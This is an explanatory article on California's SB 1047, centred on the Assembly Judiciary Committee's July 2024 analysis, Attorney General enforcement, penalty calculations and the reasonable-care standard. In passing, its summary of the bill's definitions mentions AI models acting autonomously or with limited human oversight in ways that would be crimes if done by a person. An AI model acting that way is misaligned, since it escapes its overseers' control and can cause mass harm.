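# The California Assembly Judiciary Committee's analysis of SB 1047: liability and Attorney General enforcement

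## The bill and what the committee was asked to decide

Senate Bill 1047, the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act, was a 2024 California bill that would have required developers of the largest AI models to plan and test for catastrophic risks. It would also have let the state's Attorney General sue developers who failed to do so. Senator Scott Wiener of San Francisco introduced it in February with the backing of the advocacy groups Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security California Action and Encode Justice. The Legislature passed it in late August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29.

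The bill's enforcement section was completely rewritten in the Assembly Judiciary Committee, which heard the bill on July 2. The committee's staff had published a report on the bill the day before. CalMatters' *SB 1047* (2024), a web page that collects the bill's official documents, includes the report's text. The report, by Alison Merrilees and Nicole Larson, is based on the June 20 version of the bill and summarizes it as it would read with the amendments then proposed. The account of the bill's definitions and duties below follows that summary, and later versions changed several of them.

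### Covered models and critical harms

The bill's main duties concerned "covered models". Merrilees and Larson explained that, until 2027, a model could qualify in two ways. It could be trained from scratch with more than 10^26 computing operations at a cost above $100 million, which the developer would estimate from average cloud prices at the start of training. Or it could be made by fine-tuning (further training) an existing covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations. From 2027, a new state office, the Frontier Model Division, could change both computing thresholds but not the $100 million floor. Wiener's office told the staff that no model at the time was thought to have crossed 10^26 operations.

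The fine-tuning threshold matters for enforcement because it determines who the defendant is. A company that fine-tuned someone else's covered model using 4 × 10^25 operations would become the developer of a new covered model and take on all of a developer's duties. If the company used a tenth of that computing power, the result would be a "covered model derivative", and the original developer would still have to guard against harm the derivative might do.

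The harm in question was "critical harm", which covered:

- the creation or use of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon that results in mass casualties;
- mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, where a model supplied precise instructions for the attack;
- mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from a model acting with limited human oversight, where the conduct would be a crime requiring intent, recklessness or gross negligence if a person did it;
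- other grave harms to public safety of comparable severity.

The bill did not count harm from information that was publicly available elsewhere. It also excluded harm from a covered model combined with other software, if the model did not materially contribute to that software's ability to cause the harm.

The bill's duties concerned the risk of critical harm, so a developer who skipped one would break the law even if no such harm occurred.

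### What a developer had to do

Most of the developer's duties applied before training. The developer had to protect the model against theft and misuse, make it possible to shut the model down fully, and adopt a written safety and security protocol. The protocol had to specify tests and the results that would be enough to show that the model posed no unreasonable risk of critical harm. It had to state its requirements precisely enough for an outsider to tell whether the developer had followed them, and describe the testing in enough detail for an outsider to repeat it. Senior staff were responsible for compliance. The shutdown duty covered only copies that the developer still controlled, and this limit mattered a good deal to people who release models openly.

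Before using or releasing the model, the developer had to assess whether it could cause a critical harm and put reasonable safeguards in place. If an unreasonable risk remained, the developer could not release the model or use it commercially or publicly.

After that came a paper trail. Merrilees and Larson listed these obligations:

- a copy of the protocol for the Frontier Model Division, with any changes to follow within 10 business days;
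- a yearly certificate of compliance, signed under penalty of perjury by the chief technology officer or someone more senior;
- a yearly audit by an independent third party from January 1, 2028;
- a report of any safety incident within 72 hours, which included theft of the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behavior) and a model acting on its own without a user's request.

The Division would review the certificates and advise the Attorney General on possible violations. A prosecutor would therefore start with the developer's written promises and an auditor's opinion on whether the developer had kept them.

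The bill also required identity checks for customers of large computing clusters, required public price lists, and set out plans for a public cloud cluster called CalCompute. Little of this affects how a case against a developer would proceed.

### What a bill analysis is, and why this one came from Judiciary

Staff of California's legislative committees write an analysis of each bill before a hearing, so a bill heard by several committees has several analyses. BillSponsor's tracking page, *California Senate Bill 1047* (2024), lists seven from June 17 onward, including "07/01/24- Assembly Judiciary". That analysis is easy to confuse with an earlier one, the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), which a different staff wrote about the March 20 version of the bill for a hearing on April 2.

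Members vote on the bill, not the committee's analysis, which has no force of law. When a statute's wording is ambiguous, California courts may consult an analysis as evidence of what legislators meant, though the statute's own words come first. SB 1047 never became law, so courts have had no reason to consult this one. It is now useful as a record of how the committee's lawyers understood the enforcement section in July 2024. It still has to be read with care, because it mixes the staff's own reading with statements from the bill's author and letters from both sides, which do not necessarily reflect the committee's opinion.

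The Assembly sent the bill to two policy committees on June 3, according to FastDemocracy (2024), another bill tracker. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection took it up first and considered which models the bill should cover, what duties it should impose, and which agency should be responsible. In *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), the analysis for the June 18 hearing, the committee's staff called the requirements "not onerous" and the framework strong. They left enforcement and whistleblower protection unfinished, relying on Wiener's commitment to keep working on both.

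Those pieces fell within the Judiciary Committee's usual work, which covers the civil law side of legislation, including court procedure, contracts and liability. The committee received 513 bills over the two-year session. The California Assembly Judiciary Committee's *Bill Summary* for 2023–24 lists SB 1047 under "Damages and Civil Penalties", alongside bills on avocado oil and cannabis advertising. A bill that creates a new kind of lawsuit goes to the committee whatever its subject, and members could consider whether the lawsuit made sense without a settled view of AI risk.

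### The July 1 analysis

Merrilees was the committee's chief counsel. She and Larson opened the analysis by asking members whether developers of covered models should have to act against catastrophic risks, with civil penalties if they fail, and whether employees who report dangers should be protected from retaliation under rules specific to AI. The analysis then gives a synopsis, a long numbered summary of the bill, a survey of existing law, the staff's comments with the text of the amendments, and the arguments and positions of outside groups.

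The Assembly Judiciary Committee's analysis states that the "vast majority" of SB 1047's provisions lay outside the committee's jurisdiction. It names three matters within that jurisdiction: civil penalties, whistleblower rights, and guidance for the jury instructions that courts would use in cases under the bill.

On those matters, the committee staff thought the June 20 text needed repair. It directed courts to look past corporate structures and hold affiliated companies jointly liable, but gave no legal standard for doing so. It authorized punitive damages "in a somewhat confusing manner". Its whistleblower section mostly repeated existing law and left out employees who report dangerous conduct that is not yet illegal. Its list of factors for jury instructions was perhaps too technical. Its definition of critical harm required deciding whether a machine had committed a serious or violent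 felony, which the staff thought made little sense for something without a brain or body. The staff called the bill "well-intentioned and ambitious" and treated these defects as fixable.

The background pages are weaker. Merrilees and Larson presented the 2017 WannaCry ransomware and the 2021 Colonial Pipeline attack as examples of AI-driven crime, but neither attack is known to have depended on AI. They also placed the Frontier Model Division in the Department of Technology in one passage and in the Government Operations Agency, where the June 20 version had it, in another. The comments on enforcement do not depend on these passages.

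Just under 50 organizations registered support for the bill, including AI safety groups such as Redwood Research and the Future of Life Institute, the service workers' union SEIU California, and Consumer Watchdog. More than 150 opposed it, including the California Chamber of Commerce, IBM, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and many small startups. The startup accelerator Y Combinator wrote on behalf of dozens of them to object to the burden of liability, the computing threshold, the shutdown requirement and vague language. Google opposed the bill unless amended, and Meta registered "concerns". The Electronic Frontier Foundation and Oakland Privacy would support it if amended.

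The number of letters for and against the bill is weak evidence of its merits, and some of the letters were out of date. Oakland Privacy, for example, wanted independent review of "positive safety determinations", a mechanism that is not in the version the staff summarized.

### The amendments

The analysis set out five groups of changes. Most are attributed to Wiener in its headings, and the whistleblower changes to Wiener and the committee jointly, so "the committee's amendments" is shorthand for a negotiated text.

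1. **Enforcement.** The old section came out entirely. The new one said which failures were unlawful, who could sue over them and what a court could order, although several remedies, including the formula for penalties, carried over.
2. **Whistleblowers.** Employees gained protection for telling the Attorney General or the Labor Commissioner about an unreasonable risk of critical harm, even where the employer had broken no law and even where the model was too small to be a covered model. The staff's reasoning drew on an open letter of June 2024 in which current and former employees of AI companies pointed out that ordinary whistleblower law protects reports of illegal acts, while many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated.
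3. **Jury instructions.** Broader factors replaced the technical list.
4. **Critical harm.** The felony wording gave way to the test of limited oversight and criminal conduct described above. The requirement of "precise instructions" for cyberattacks and the exclusion for combined software were new too.
5. **Audits.** The June 20 text had merely asked for a certificate from an accredited auditor. The amendments specified a yearly audit and the contents of the report, and the Division would publish guidance for auditors in place of accrediting them.

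The fourth group may matter as much as the first to a developer worried about being sued. A narrower definition of critical harm leaves the developer with fewer risks to guard against, and so fewer ways to fall short.

### The hearing on July 2

The California Assembly Judiciary Committee's *Agenda* (2024) listed SB 1047 tenth of the day's twenty bills. Wiener began by accepting the amendments. In CalMatters' transcript, he described them as whistleblower protections, a restructured enforcement section, and technical changes that came out of the Privacy Committee, and promised to keep refining the bill.

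Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, and Sunny Gandhi of Encode Justice spoke for the bill. Laura Bennett of the California Chamber of Commerce and Ion Stoica, a computer scientist at Berkeley, spoke against it. Bennett said the Chamber was still studying how the amendments affected liability and expected to still have objections. Stoica predicted that the bill would discourage open-source work in California and leave everyone using models from abroad, probably from China.

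Assembly Member Damon Connolly asked the opponents why the public should rely on voluntary promises when the harms were catastrophic. Stoica answered that both the risks and the tests for them were still hypothetical. He argued that if research were funded and credible benchmarks published, public pressure would make companies do well on them, and if some then refused, there would be something definite to mandate. Hendrycks replied that companies' commitments had already proved unreliable, and cited Meta's decision to disband its responsible AI team. Stoica had a point that the tests were immature, but his remedy depends on companies caring about the benchmarks, which Connolly doubted.

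Another member, Joe Patterson, raised the concerns most relevant to the committee's own work. He thought testing was a good idea but worried that the penalties were heavy-handed for something nobody was yet testing, and that they might drive investment away. Wiener answered that only the Attorney General could sue over these duties, and would do so rarely.

The motion was to pass the bill as amended and send it to the Appropriations Committee. The chair, Ash Kalra, held the roll open for absent members. The final count was 9 to 1, with two of the twelve members not voting. Patterson later voted against the bill on the Assembly floor.

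### Later versions and the veto

The bill changed a good deal between the committee's approval and its arrival at the governor's desk. The dates below come from FastDemocracy and BillSponsor, and the descriptions of the bill's contents come mainly from the official digests that CalMatters reproduces.

| Version | What changed |
|---|---|
| June 20, 2024 | Privacy Committee amendments: no more exemption for models that developers had judged safe in advance; third-party audits from 2028. This was the text before the Judiciary Committee. |
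| July 3, 2024 | Judiciary amendments: new enforcement section, wider whistleblower protection, revised definition of critical harm, fuller audit rules. |
| August 19, 2024 | No Frontier Model Division; developers report to the Attorney General. A statement of compliance replaces the certificate under penalty of perjury. Audits start in 2026. |
| August 22, 2024 | Further amendments, with no change of substance in the official digest. The Assembly passed this version 48–16 on August 28, and the Senate agreed 30–9 the next day. |
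| Enrolled text, September 3, 2024 | Final version, presented to the governor on September 9. |

The August amendments also changed the developer's central duty from giving "reasonable assurance" to taking "reasonable care". Senate staff wrote that the Assembly's changes as a whole "drastically narrow the requirements imposed on developers". Some of the July 1 analysis therefore does not match the final bill, including which agency was to receive the reports.

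In his veto message, reprinted by CalMatters, Newsom objected that the bill regulated models by their cost and computing power and ignored whether they were used in high-risk settings or for critical decisions. He wrote that smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous, so the bill could give the public a false sense of security while imposing stringent rules on even the basic functions of large models. He wanted a framework based on evidence about how AI systems and their capabilities were developing. He did not object to the penalties or to the Attorney General's role. He agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, and wrote that severe consequences for bad actors "must be clear and enforceable."

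## Bringing an Attorney General case and calculating the penalty

The bill's enforcement rules were in § 22606 of a proposed new chapter of the Business and Professions Code. They enforced the duties of developers (§ 22603) and operators of computing clusters (§ 22604), as well as duties concerning prices (§ 22605) and whistleblowers (§ 22607). CalMatters reproduces the June 20 and July 3 wording. The enrolled text is the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024).

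| § 22606 | June 20 | July 3 | Enrolled text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may sue | Attorney General | Attorney General; Labor Commissioner in some whistleblower cases | Attorney General |
| Unlawful acts | Any violation of the chapter | Listed breaches of §§ 22603, 22604, 22605 and 22607 | Any violation of the chapter, which no longer has a § 22605 |
| Condition for a penalty based on computing cost | Violation in 2026 or later | Violation in 2026 or later | Violation in 2026 or later that causes harm or is an imminent risk or threat to public safety |
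| Condition for an injunction | Harm or imminent risk | Harm or imminent risk | None stated |
| Damages | For "persons aggrieved" | Recipient not stated | Recipient not stated |
| Attorney's fees | Not mentioned | Yes | Yes |

"Harm" in this table means death, bodily injury, property damage, or theft. The threshold is much lower than for critical harm, and an injury to one person would meet it.

Merrilees and Larson said the June section was replaced to make clear which acts broke the law, give the Labor Commissioner a role, and clarify the remedies. They did not argue that the old penalties were too high or too low, and the percentages stayed the same. Their account of the old text is unreliable in places. They wrote that the bill "in print" let the Attorney General seek orders to modify a model and collect attorney's fees, but both provisions come from the replacement and do not appear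 in the June 20 text.

### Who could sue, and over what

In all three versions, members of the public who wanted a developer penalized could only ask the Attorney General to act. The staff analysis noted that neither the June text nor the amendments created a private right of action. Oakland Privacy wanted a limited one for people harmed in critical safety incidents. Q8 Empowering Change, a nonprofit, wanted one because it doubted that public agencies could afford to enforce the bill. That concern had some basis, since the Assembly Appropriations Committee's staff estimated in August that enforcement might cost the Department of Justice between the high hundreds of thousands and the low millions of dollars a year. One contested case against a large technology company could easily use up that amount.

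The July text added the Labor Commissioner, who handles California wage and retaliation complaints, as a second plaintiff. Under § 22606(b)(2), the Commissioner could sue over whistleblower violations that also broke the Labor Code. Section 22606(c) gave the Commissioner the same remedies as the Attorney General, so the Commissioner could apparently have sought 10 percent of a model's computing cost over a company's mistreatment of one employee.

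The August amendments removed this power. The enrolled text left such cases to the Attorney General and applied the Labor Code's penalty of up to $10,000 per employee for each violation. Employees could still report dangers to the Commissioner, and an employee who suffered retaliation could ask a court for temporary relief under § 22607(b).

The committee's July list of unlawful acts was clearer than the June wording, but it also exposed some odd results. A developer that failed to publish a uniform price schedule faced the same maximum penalty as one that released a dangerous model without testing it. A cluster operator that failed to check a customer's identity faced a penalty based on the cost of training "the covered model", even though the operator had not trained a model and the customer might not have trained one either. Less than seven weeks later, the August amendments dropped the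 list and went back to a general right to sue over "a violation of this chapter". They also deleted the pricing rules and gave cluster operators a separate penalty.

### What a court could order

**Injunctions.** Under the July text, a court could order a developer to modify, shut down or delete a model only if the model had caused harm or posed an imminent risk. That condition applied to every injunction under the section, so if a developer refused to write a safety and security protocol, the Attorney General could seek a fine but apparently not an order requiring the protocol, unless a judge was willing to grant one under the catch-all for "any other relief".

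The enrolled text reversed this. Section 22606(a)(4) allowed injunctions without any stated condition, and the harm condition moved to the penalty. In *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, Nathan Calvin explained the change for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's sponsors. He wrote that injunctions would remain hard to obtain because existing California law already limits them to wrongful acts that threaten irreparable injury.

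The standard for an injunction might have been lower for a public prosecutor. In *IT Corp. v. County of Imperial* (1983), the California Supreme Court held that when a government body seeks a preliminary injunction under a law that expressly provides for one, and shows that it will probably win, the court presumes that the harm to the public outweighs the harm to the defendant.

The August amendments also removed shutdown and deletion from the listed remedies. In April, CalChamber (2024), the California Chamber of Commerce's news service, had called model deletion excessively harsh. A judge could presumably still have ordered either one under the catch-all provision.

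Under the June text, "persons aggrieved" could receive money but had no right to sue for it. Later versions let the Attorney General recover "monetary damages" without specifying whether they were for victims or for the state's own losses. The enrolled text sent penalties to a state fund for public-rights enforcement but did not specify where damages would go. Victims could still bring their own negligence suits under existing law.

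The July and enrolled texts tied punitive damages to Civil Code § 3294(a), which requires clear and convincing evidence of oppression, fraud or malice, and adds the award to actual damages. Malice includes despicable conduct in willful and conscious disregard of other people's safety. A late audit would not qualify, but releasing a model after reading test results that showed it could help build a weapon might, if someone was then hurt.

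A court could hold related companies jointly liable if they had structured themselves to avoid liability and that structure would frustrate recovery. The staff had complained that the June text set no legal standard for this. The replacement kept nearly the same two conditions and added "to the maximum extent allowed by law", which does little to supply one. The staff quoted *Barton v. Alexander Hamilton Life* (2003) on this point, but that case concerns proof for punitive damages. A more useful addition in July voided contract terms that shifted a developer's liability to its users.

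### What evidence the Attorney General could demand

Once the August amendments had abolished the Frontier Model Division, a developer's paperwork went straight to the prosecutor. Under the enrolled text, the Attorney General could draw on:

- the safety and security protocol, redacted by default and in full on request (§ 22603(a)(7));
- the auditor's report, on the same terms (§ 22603(e)(6));
- the yearly statement of compliance, with the developer's own assessment of what critical harms the model might cause and whether the protocol might fail to prevent them (§ 22603(f));
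- incident reports (§ 22603(g));
- cluster operators' records of their customers, which they had to keep for seven years and hand over on request (§ 22604(a)(5));
- disclosures from employees (§ 22607).

Section 22603(b)(2) required developers to record their tests in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them, and to keep the records for five years after the model was withdrawn. It did not require them to give the records to the Attorney General on request. This is a notable gap, because a prosecutor might have needed a subpoena to get the test results. The statement of compliance would probably have been the most valuable document at trial, because a senior officer had to sign an account of what could go wrong. Company lawyers would have worded it very carefully for the same reason.

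### The penalty formula

The maximum civil penalty for a first violation was 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, rising to 30 percent for any later violation. Merrilees and Larson conceded that a lay reader might not know what this meant in dollars and wrote that "presumably it would be a substantial amount". They quoted background from Wiener's office on how computing power relates to performance but did not calculate a dollar figure.

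In April, CalChamber quoted an earlier version of the bill that allowed a penalty of up to 10 percent of "the cost, excluding labor cost" of developing the model. That cost could have included data, equipment and failed experiments, and the parties would have had to argue over the developer's accounts. By June 20, the penalty was based only on the cost of computing power, priced at "average market prices of cloud compute at the time of training".

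Because the calculation used market prices, a company that trained on its own chips was treated like one that rented them, and a discount from a cloud partner made no difference. The price was fixed at the time of training, so the maximum penalty would not shrink as computing got cheaper. The bill let developers reasonably estimate the cost themselves when deciding whether a model was covered, but not when the penalty was calculated.

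The bill would have left some questions to the courts. It named no index for computing prices, which vary a lot with the length of the rental. It did not specify whether abandoned training runs counted or how to count violations. If a developer of a model with $100 million in training compute breached three requirements and a court treated each breach as a separate violation, the maximum penalty would be $10 million for the first and $30 million for each of the other two, or $70 million in all. The bill also gave judges no factors for choosing an amount below the maximum.

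The enrolled text capped penalties for cluster operators and auditors at $50,000 for a first violation, $100,000 for a later one, and $10 million in total for related violations. The drafting was careless. The clause on auditors cites paragraph (6) of § 22603(e), which covers the developer's duty to publish the report, but the ban on auditors' misrepresentations is in paragraph (7). The dollar amounts for single violations refer only to § 22604, which applies to cluster operators.

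### Working out the maximum

A new model was "covered" only if its training cost more than $100 million, so the maximum penalties for such a model started at about $10 million and $30 million.

For a model at the threshold of 10^26 operations, the cost depends on the hardware. Suppose each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second, roughly 40 percent of the rated speed of an Nvidia H100, and rents for $2 an hour:

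- 10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^14) = 2.5 × 10^11 chip-seconds, or about 69 million chip-hours.
- 69.4 million chip-hours × $2 = about $139 million.
- The maximum penalty is $13.9 million for a first violation and $41.7 million for a later one.

These figures are sensitive to the assumptions. If the rental price fell below about $1.44 an hour, or if the developer got twice as much useful work from each chip, the same run would cost less than $100 million and the bill would not cover the model.

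| Training run | Computing cost | First violation | Later violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest covered fine-tuning run (enrolled text) | $10 million | $1 million | $3 million |
| Smallest covered new model | $100 million | $10 million | $30 million |
| 10^26 operations, assumptions above | $139 million | $13.9 million | $41.7 million |
| A much larger run | $1 billion | $100 million | $300 million |

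The fine-tuning row is calculated from the cost of fine-tuning alone, but the bill did not settle whether a court would also count the cost of the original model.

The bill's damage threshold for critical harm was $500 million. A penalty of $13.9 million is less than 3 percent of that, and the maximum for a first violation would reach $500 million only if the training run cost $5 billion. Damages could be added, with no cap, so the penalty was only part of a developer's potential liability after a disaster, but the main part when nobody had been hurt.

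Training cost is only a rough guide to how dangerous a model is. According to material from Wiener's office, computing power predicts a model's average performance well, but its performance on a particular task less well. Most of the critical harms depend on particular tasks, such as helping someone make a pathogen. Two models that cost the same to train can also differ greatly in their safeguards. Newsom wrote in his veto message that small specialized models can be dangerous too.

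Training cost is also a weak measure of ability to pay. A startup may have spent most of the money it raised on training, while for Alphabet, which had revenue of about $307 billion in 2023, $41.7 million is a little over an hour's revenue. The European Union's AI Act sets its maximum fine for providers of general-purpose models at 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. That reflects ability to pay better, though it is no better as a measure of danger. The best argument for the SB 1047 formula is that computing cost is fairly easy to estimate, hard to hide, and rises with the size of the model, so penalties can grow without the law being amended.

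### Suing before anyone is hurt

Under the July text, the Attorney General could seek the full penalty from a developer whose model had harmed nobody. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, objected to this in a letter of July 23, 2024, that offered support for the bill if the Legislature amended it. Anthropic argued that methods for assessing catastrophic risk were too new for the state to enforce particular practices in advance. It wanted companies to write their own protocols and to face liability if a catastrophe showed that those protocols were inadequate. It would have allowed enforcement before any harm only if a company had failed to write, publish or implement a protocol, if it had made materially false statements about one, or if there was an imminent, catastrophic risk.

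The August amendments limited the penalty to violations that caused harm or were an imminent risk or threat to public safety. Calvin wrote that this answered concerns about "premature enforcement". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, then wrote to Newsom on August 21 that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

The amendments limited penalties more than Anthropic had asked. Under the enrolled text, a developer that never wrote a protocol would have owed no penalty until the failure hurt someone or created an imminent risk. A cluster operator that neglected its customer records could still be fined up to $50,000, even if no harm resulted. The Legislature did not follow Anthropic on injunctions, which the Attorney General could seek for any violation.

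The violation itself also had to cause the harm. In July, injunctions required only that the model had caused it. If a model injured someone and its developer had also skipped an audit, the Attorney General would have had to show that skipping the audit caused the injury before collecting a penalty based on computing cost.

There is a reasonable case for the limit. There was no agreed test for whether a model could cause a catastrophe, and a prosecutor with no technical staff might have punished sensible judgment calls or pushed every company toward the same paperwork. A developer that knows it will pay for the harm it causes already has a reason to look for the most effective precautions, whether or not the statute lists them.

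But this depends on the developer being able to pay. Suppose that skipping some tests saves $2 million and adds one percentage point to the chance of a $500 million accident. The expected harm is $5 million, so skipping them is a bad decision for society. Under the July text, a developer that was sure to be caught faced a penalty of up to $13.9 million and would do better to run the tests. Under the enrolled text, unless the omission counted as an imminent risk, the penalty came only with the accident, and its expected cost was at most $139,000. Deterrence would then depend on damages, which could be enough for a company able to pay $500 million. But a company that would go bankrupt first has much less to lose than the public does.

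The exception for imminent risk might have narrowed this gap, but the bill did not define the term. "Imminent" suggests a danger about to occur, while an untested model may sit on a server for months before anyone misuses it. An injunction was the better tool for such cases, if the Attorney General learned of the problem in time. On balance, the August limit looks too broad. Anthropic's version would have protected developers' judgment about what belongs in a protocol while keeping a penalty for having no protocol.

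### Penalties under SB 53 and the RAISE Act

California's SB 53, which Wiener also wrote and Newsom signed in September 2025, came closer to that arrangement. In July 2025, the bill still didn't specify the amount of the civil penalty, according to the Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. The final law caps it at $1 million per violation, according to the California Legislature's analysis, and bases the amount on the violation's severity. Only the Attorney General can sue for the penalty, which applies even if no one was hurt. Large developers are liable if they fail to publish the required documents, make false statements about their risks, fail to report a critical safety incident, or break their own published safety framework.

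SB 53 has no counterpart to SB 1047's action for damages. MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* reported that SB 53 does not make large developers liable for harm their models cause, and that Wiener advertised this when he announced the amendments. SB 53 also measures a developer's size differently, using revenue. According to the Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, late amendments raised the threshold for a large developer from $100 million to $500 million. For a developer at that threshold, the maximum penalty is 0.2 percent of a year's revenue.

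New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, also applies to developers with more than $500 million in revenue. Its maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for a later one. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 had maximums of $10 million and $30 million, the same amounts SB 1047's formula gives for a $100 million training run. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated the maximums down before she agreed to sign the bill.

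For a model that cost $139 million to train, SB 1047's maximum penalty for a first violation was almost fourteen times that of either law. But SB 53 allows a fine when a developer fails to publish its safety framework, whereas SB 1047's enrolled text would usually not have allowed one until someone was hurt.

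## Judging whether a developer took reasonable care

It would usually be easy to establish whether a developer had reported an incident within 72 hours, but much harder to establish whether it had been careful enough about catastrophic risks. The Legislature rewrote the standard for judging that care after the Judiciary Committee had finished with the bill.

### From reasonable assurance to reasonable care

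The version the committee analyzed (the June 20 text with the July amendments) required a developer to have a safety and security protocol that, if followed, "provides reasonable assurance that the developer will not produce" a covered model or derivative posing "an unreasonable risk of causing or enabling a critical harm". The only definition of reasonable assurance in the analysis, as CalMatters reproduces it, is that it "does not mean full certainty or practical certainty".

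Under the California Legislature's enrolled text, the protocol had to specify measures that would satisfy "the developer's duty to take reasonable care to avoid producing" a model or derivative with "an unreasonable risk of causing or materially enabling a critical harm". Several related duties changed too:

| Duty | Version before the committee | Enrolled text |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Name tests and results sufficient for reasonable assurance that the model poses no unreasonable risk | Identify a testing procedure that takes reasonable care to evaluate whether it does |
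| Safeguards before release | Implement reasonable safeguards | Take reasonable care to implement appropriate safeguards |
| No release if there is an unreasonable risk that the model... | "can cause or enable" a critical harm | "will cause or materially enable" a critical harm |

In the July 1 analysis, the words "reasonable care" appear only in a letter from supporters. A group of advocacy and scholarly organizations wrote that California must ensure that the few companies building extremely powerful models "take reasonable care to prevent their models from causing very serious harms". They used the phrase in its ordinary sense to describe what they wanted from the companies. Merrilees and Larson described the legal duty as "reasonable assurance", and gave a failure to provide it as an example of something the Attorney General could sue over. The analysis therefore doesn't show what the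 committee thought "reasonable care" would mean.

"Reasonable care" and "reasonable assurance" differ most when a developer has tested a model well and still doesn't know whether it is safe. A company that runs the best available tests for months and gets ambiguous results has arguably taken reasonable care, which depends on its conduct, but it may not be able to give reasonable assurance, which depends on how strong the evidence of safety is. Financial auditors use "reasonable assurance" to mean a high but not absolute level of confidence, and a court might have borrowed that meaning. Nobody in 2024 could say what it would take to reach that level for a new AI model.

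Business groups, including the California Chamber of Commerce, made a similar complaint to the committee, calling the standards vague and perhaps impossible to meet. They also objected to having to give reasonable assurance that a model did not have a "hazardous capability" or come close to one. That part of their letter was out of date because it described an exemption that the June 20 amendments had removed. The test in July was whether the model posed an unreasonable risk, which is less demanding. But the complaint about assurance still had merit, because the bill defined "reasonable assurance" only by what it was not.

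Calvin, the sponsor's lawyer, explained the August change by pointing out that models can behave unexpectedly and that developers cannot foresee every harm. He described reasonable care as the most common standard in existing tort liability (civil liability for injuries) and presented the new wording mainly as a clarification. Consumer Watchdog, which had supported the bill, listed the new wording alongside changes that loosened companies' liability. According to CalChamber's *2025 Business Issues* (2025), the amendments changed only peripheral parts of the bill and left developers with "untenable liability risks".

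The change probably mattered more than the Chamber acknowledged, because judges have long experience of deciding whether someone took reasonable care. But its effect was smaller than a reader might infer from the new wording, because the ban on release did not depend on care. A developer with ambiguous test results could have met every duty of care and still have broken the law by releasing the model, if a court found that the remaining risk was unreasonable.

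### Unreasonable risk and material enablement

The bill did not define "unreasonable risk". An unsigned summary of the August text, *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary*, explains it as a risk that a reasonable person would not find reasonable, which gives little guidance. In negligence cases, courts generally weigh how likely and how serious a harm is against the burden of preventing it and the usefulness of the activity.

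Suppose a safeguard costs $1 million and would cut the chance of a $500 million attack from 1 percent to 0.5 percent. It prevents $2.5 million of expected damage, so leaving it out looks unreasonable. If the safeguard would instead cut the chance from 0.1 percent to 0.05 percent, it prevents only $250,000, and the developer has a decent argument for leaving it out. Nobody has reliable figures for these probabilities. Expert witnesses would disagree by a factor of ten or more, so the finding could easily depend on which expert the court believed.

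The change from "enabling" to "materially enabling" concerns how much the developer contributed to someone else's crime. The enrolled text also excluded harms that the developer's creation, storage, use or release of the model did not cause or materially enable. Calvin gave the example of a criminal who modifies a safe model to make it dangerous but could just as easily have built a dangerous one from scratch. In that case, the developer is not responsible because access to the model "didn't help".

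The *Section-By-Section Summary* predicts a slightly different test, in which judges would often ask whether the criminal could have caused the harm anyway. The two tests conflict when a model saves an attacker six months of work on something the attacker would eventually have managed alone. Calvin's example would not excuse the developer, because the model clearly helped, but the summary's test might, and the bill did not settle the point.

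The August amendments also narrowed the exclusion for publicly available information to information an ordinary person could reasonably find. Calvin wrote that the bill would still cover a model that pieced together a weapon from obscure virology papers, even though every paper was public.

### The four factors

Section 22606(b) of the enrolled text listed four considerations for deciding whether a developer had exercised reasonable care:

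1. the quality of its safety and security protocol;
2. how faithfully it implemented and followed the protocol;
3. whether the protocol and the way the developer carried it out were "inferior, comparable, or superior" to what companies with similarly powerful models did;
4. how rigorously it investigated, documented, evaluated and managed the risks of critical harm.

The factors in the August text grew out of the guidance on jury instructions that the Judiciary Committee had looked at in July. The June 20 text had five factors, including whether following the protocol might plausibly have avoided the harm. The July amendments replaced them with broader ones that no longer singled out compliance with the protocol, although jurors would still have heard about everything the developer was required to do. The guidance would have reached courts only if the Judicial Council, which makes policy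 for the state's courts, adopted instructions proposed by the Frontier Model Division. The August text applied directly to any court hearing a case, and it again singled out compliance with the protocol.

All four factors were "relevant but not conclusive". A company therefore could not protect itself simply by writing an undemanding protocol and following it. If any departure from a protocol had proved carelessness, companies would have had a strong reason to promise as little as possible. A conclusive comparison with competitors would have let the industry set its own legal standard. But because no factor was conclusive, a developer could not know in advance whether it had done enough.

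The enrolled text also required developers to consider industry best practices and guidance from bodies such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It did not require them to follow the guidance, so the Attorney General could have cited a departure from it as evidence that a developer failed to take reasonable care, but the departure alone would not have settled the question.

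### A worked example: one skipped test

Suppose the enrolled text had become law. A developer publishes a sound protocol with ten tests. In one, security experts use the model to attack a simulated power grid. The release is behind schedule and the other nine tests have gone well, so the developer skips the grid test. Three months later, a criminal group follows the model's instructions to shut down a real grid and causes $600 million in damage.

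The Attorney General's easiest claim would be that the developer broke section 22603(a)(4) by skipping the test. That section required a developer to ensure that its protocol "is implemented as written", with no exception for sensible shortcuts, so the claim would not depend on whether the developer took reasonable care. It is uncomfortable that a less careful company, whose protocol had never included the test, would not have broken the rule.

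The four factors would matter for a second claim, that the developer failed to take reasonable care to implement appropriate safeguards:

| Factor | For the developer | For the Attorney General |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of the protocol | It was sound and covered attacks on power grids. | By including the test, the developer showed that it foresaw this danger. |
| Following it | The developer ran nine tests out of ten. | It skipped the one closest to what happened. |
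| Comparison | If competitors had no such test, its protocol was better than theirs. | If competitors ran one before release, its implementation was worse. |
| Rigor | Engineers may have recorded why the other tests covered the same ground. | The files may contain no reason except the release date. |

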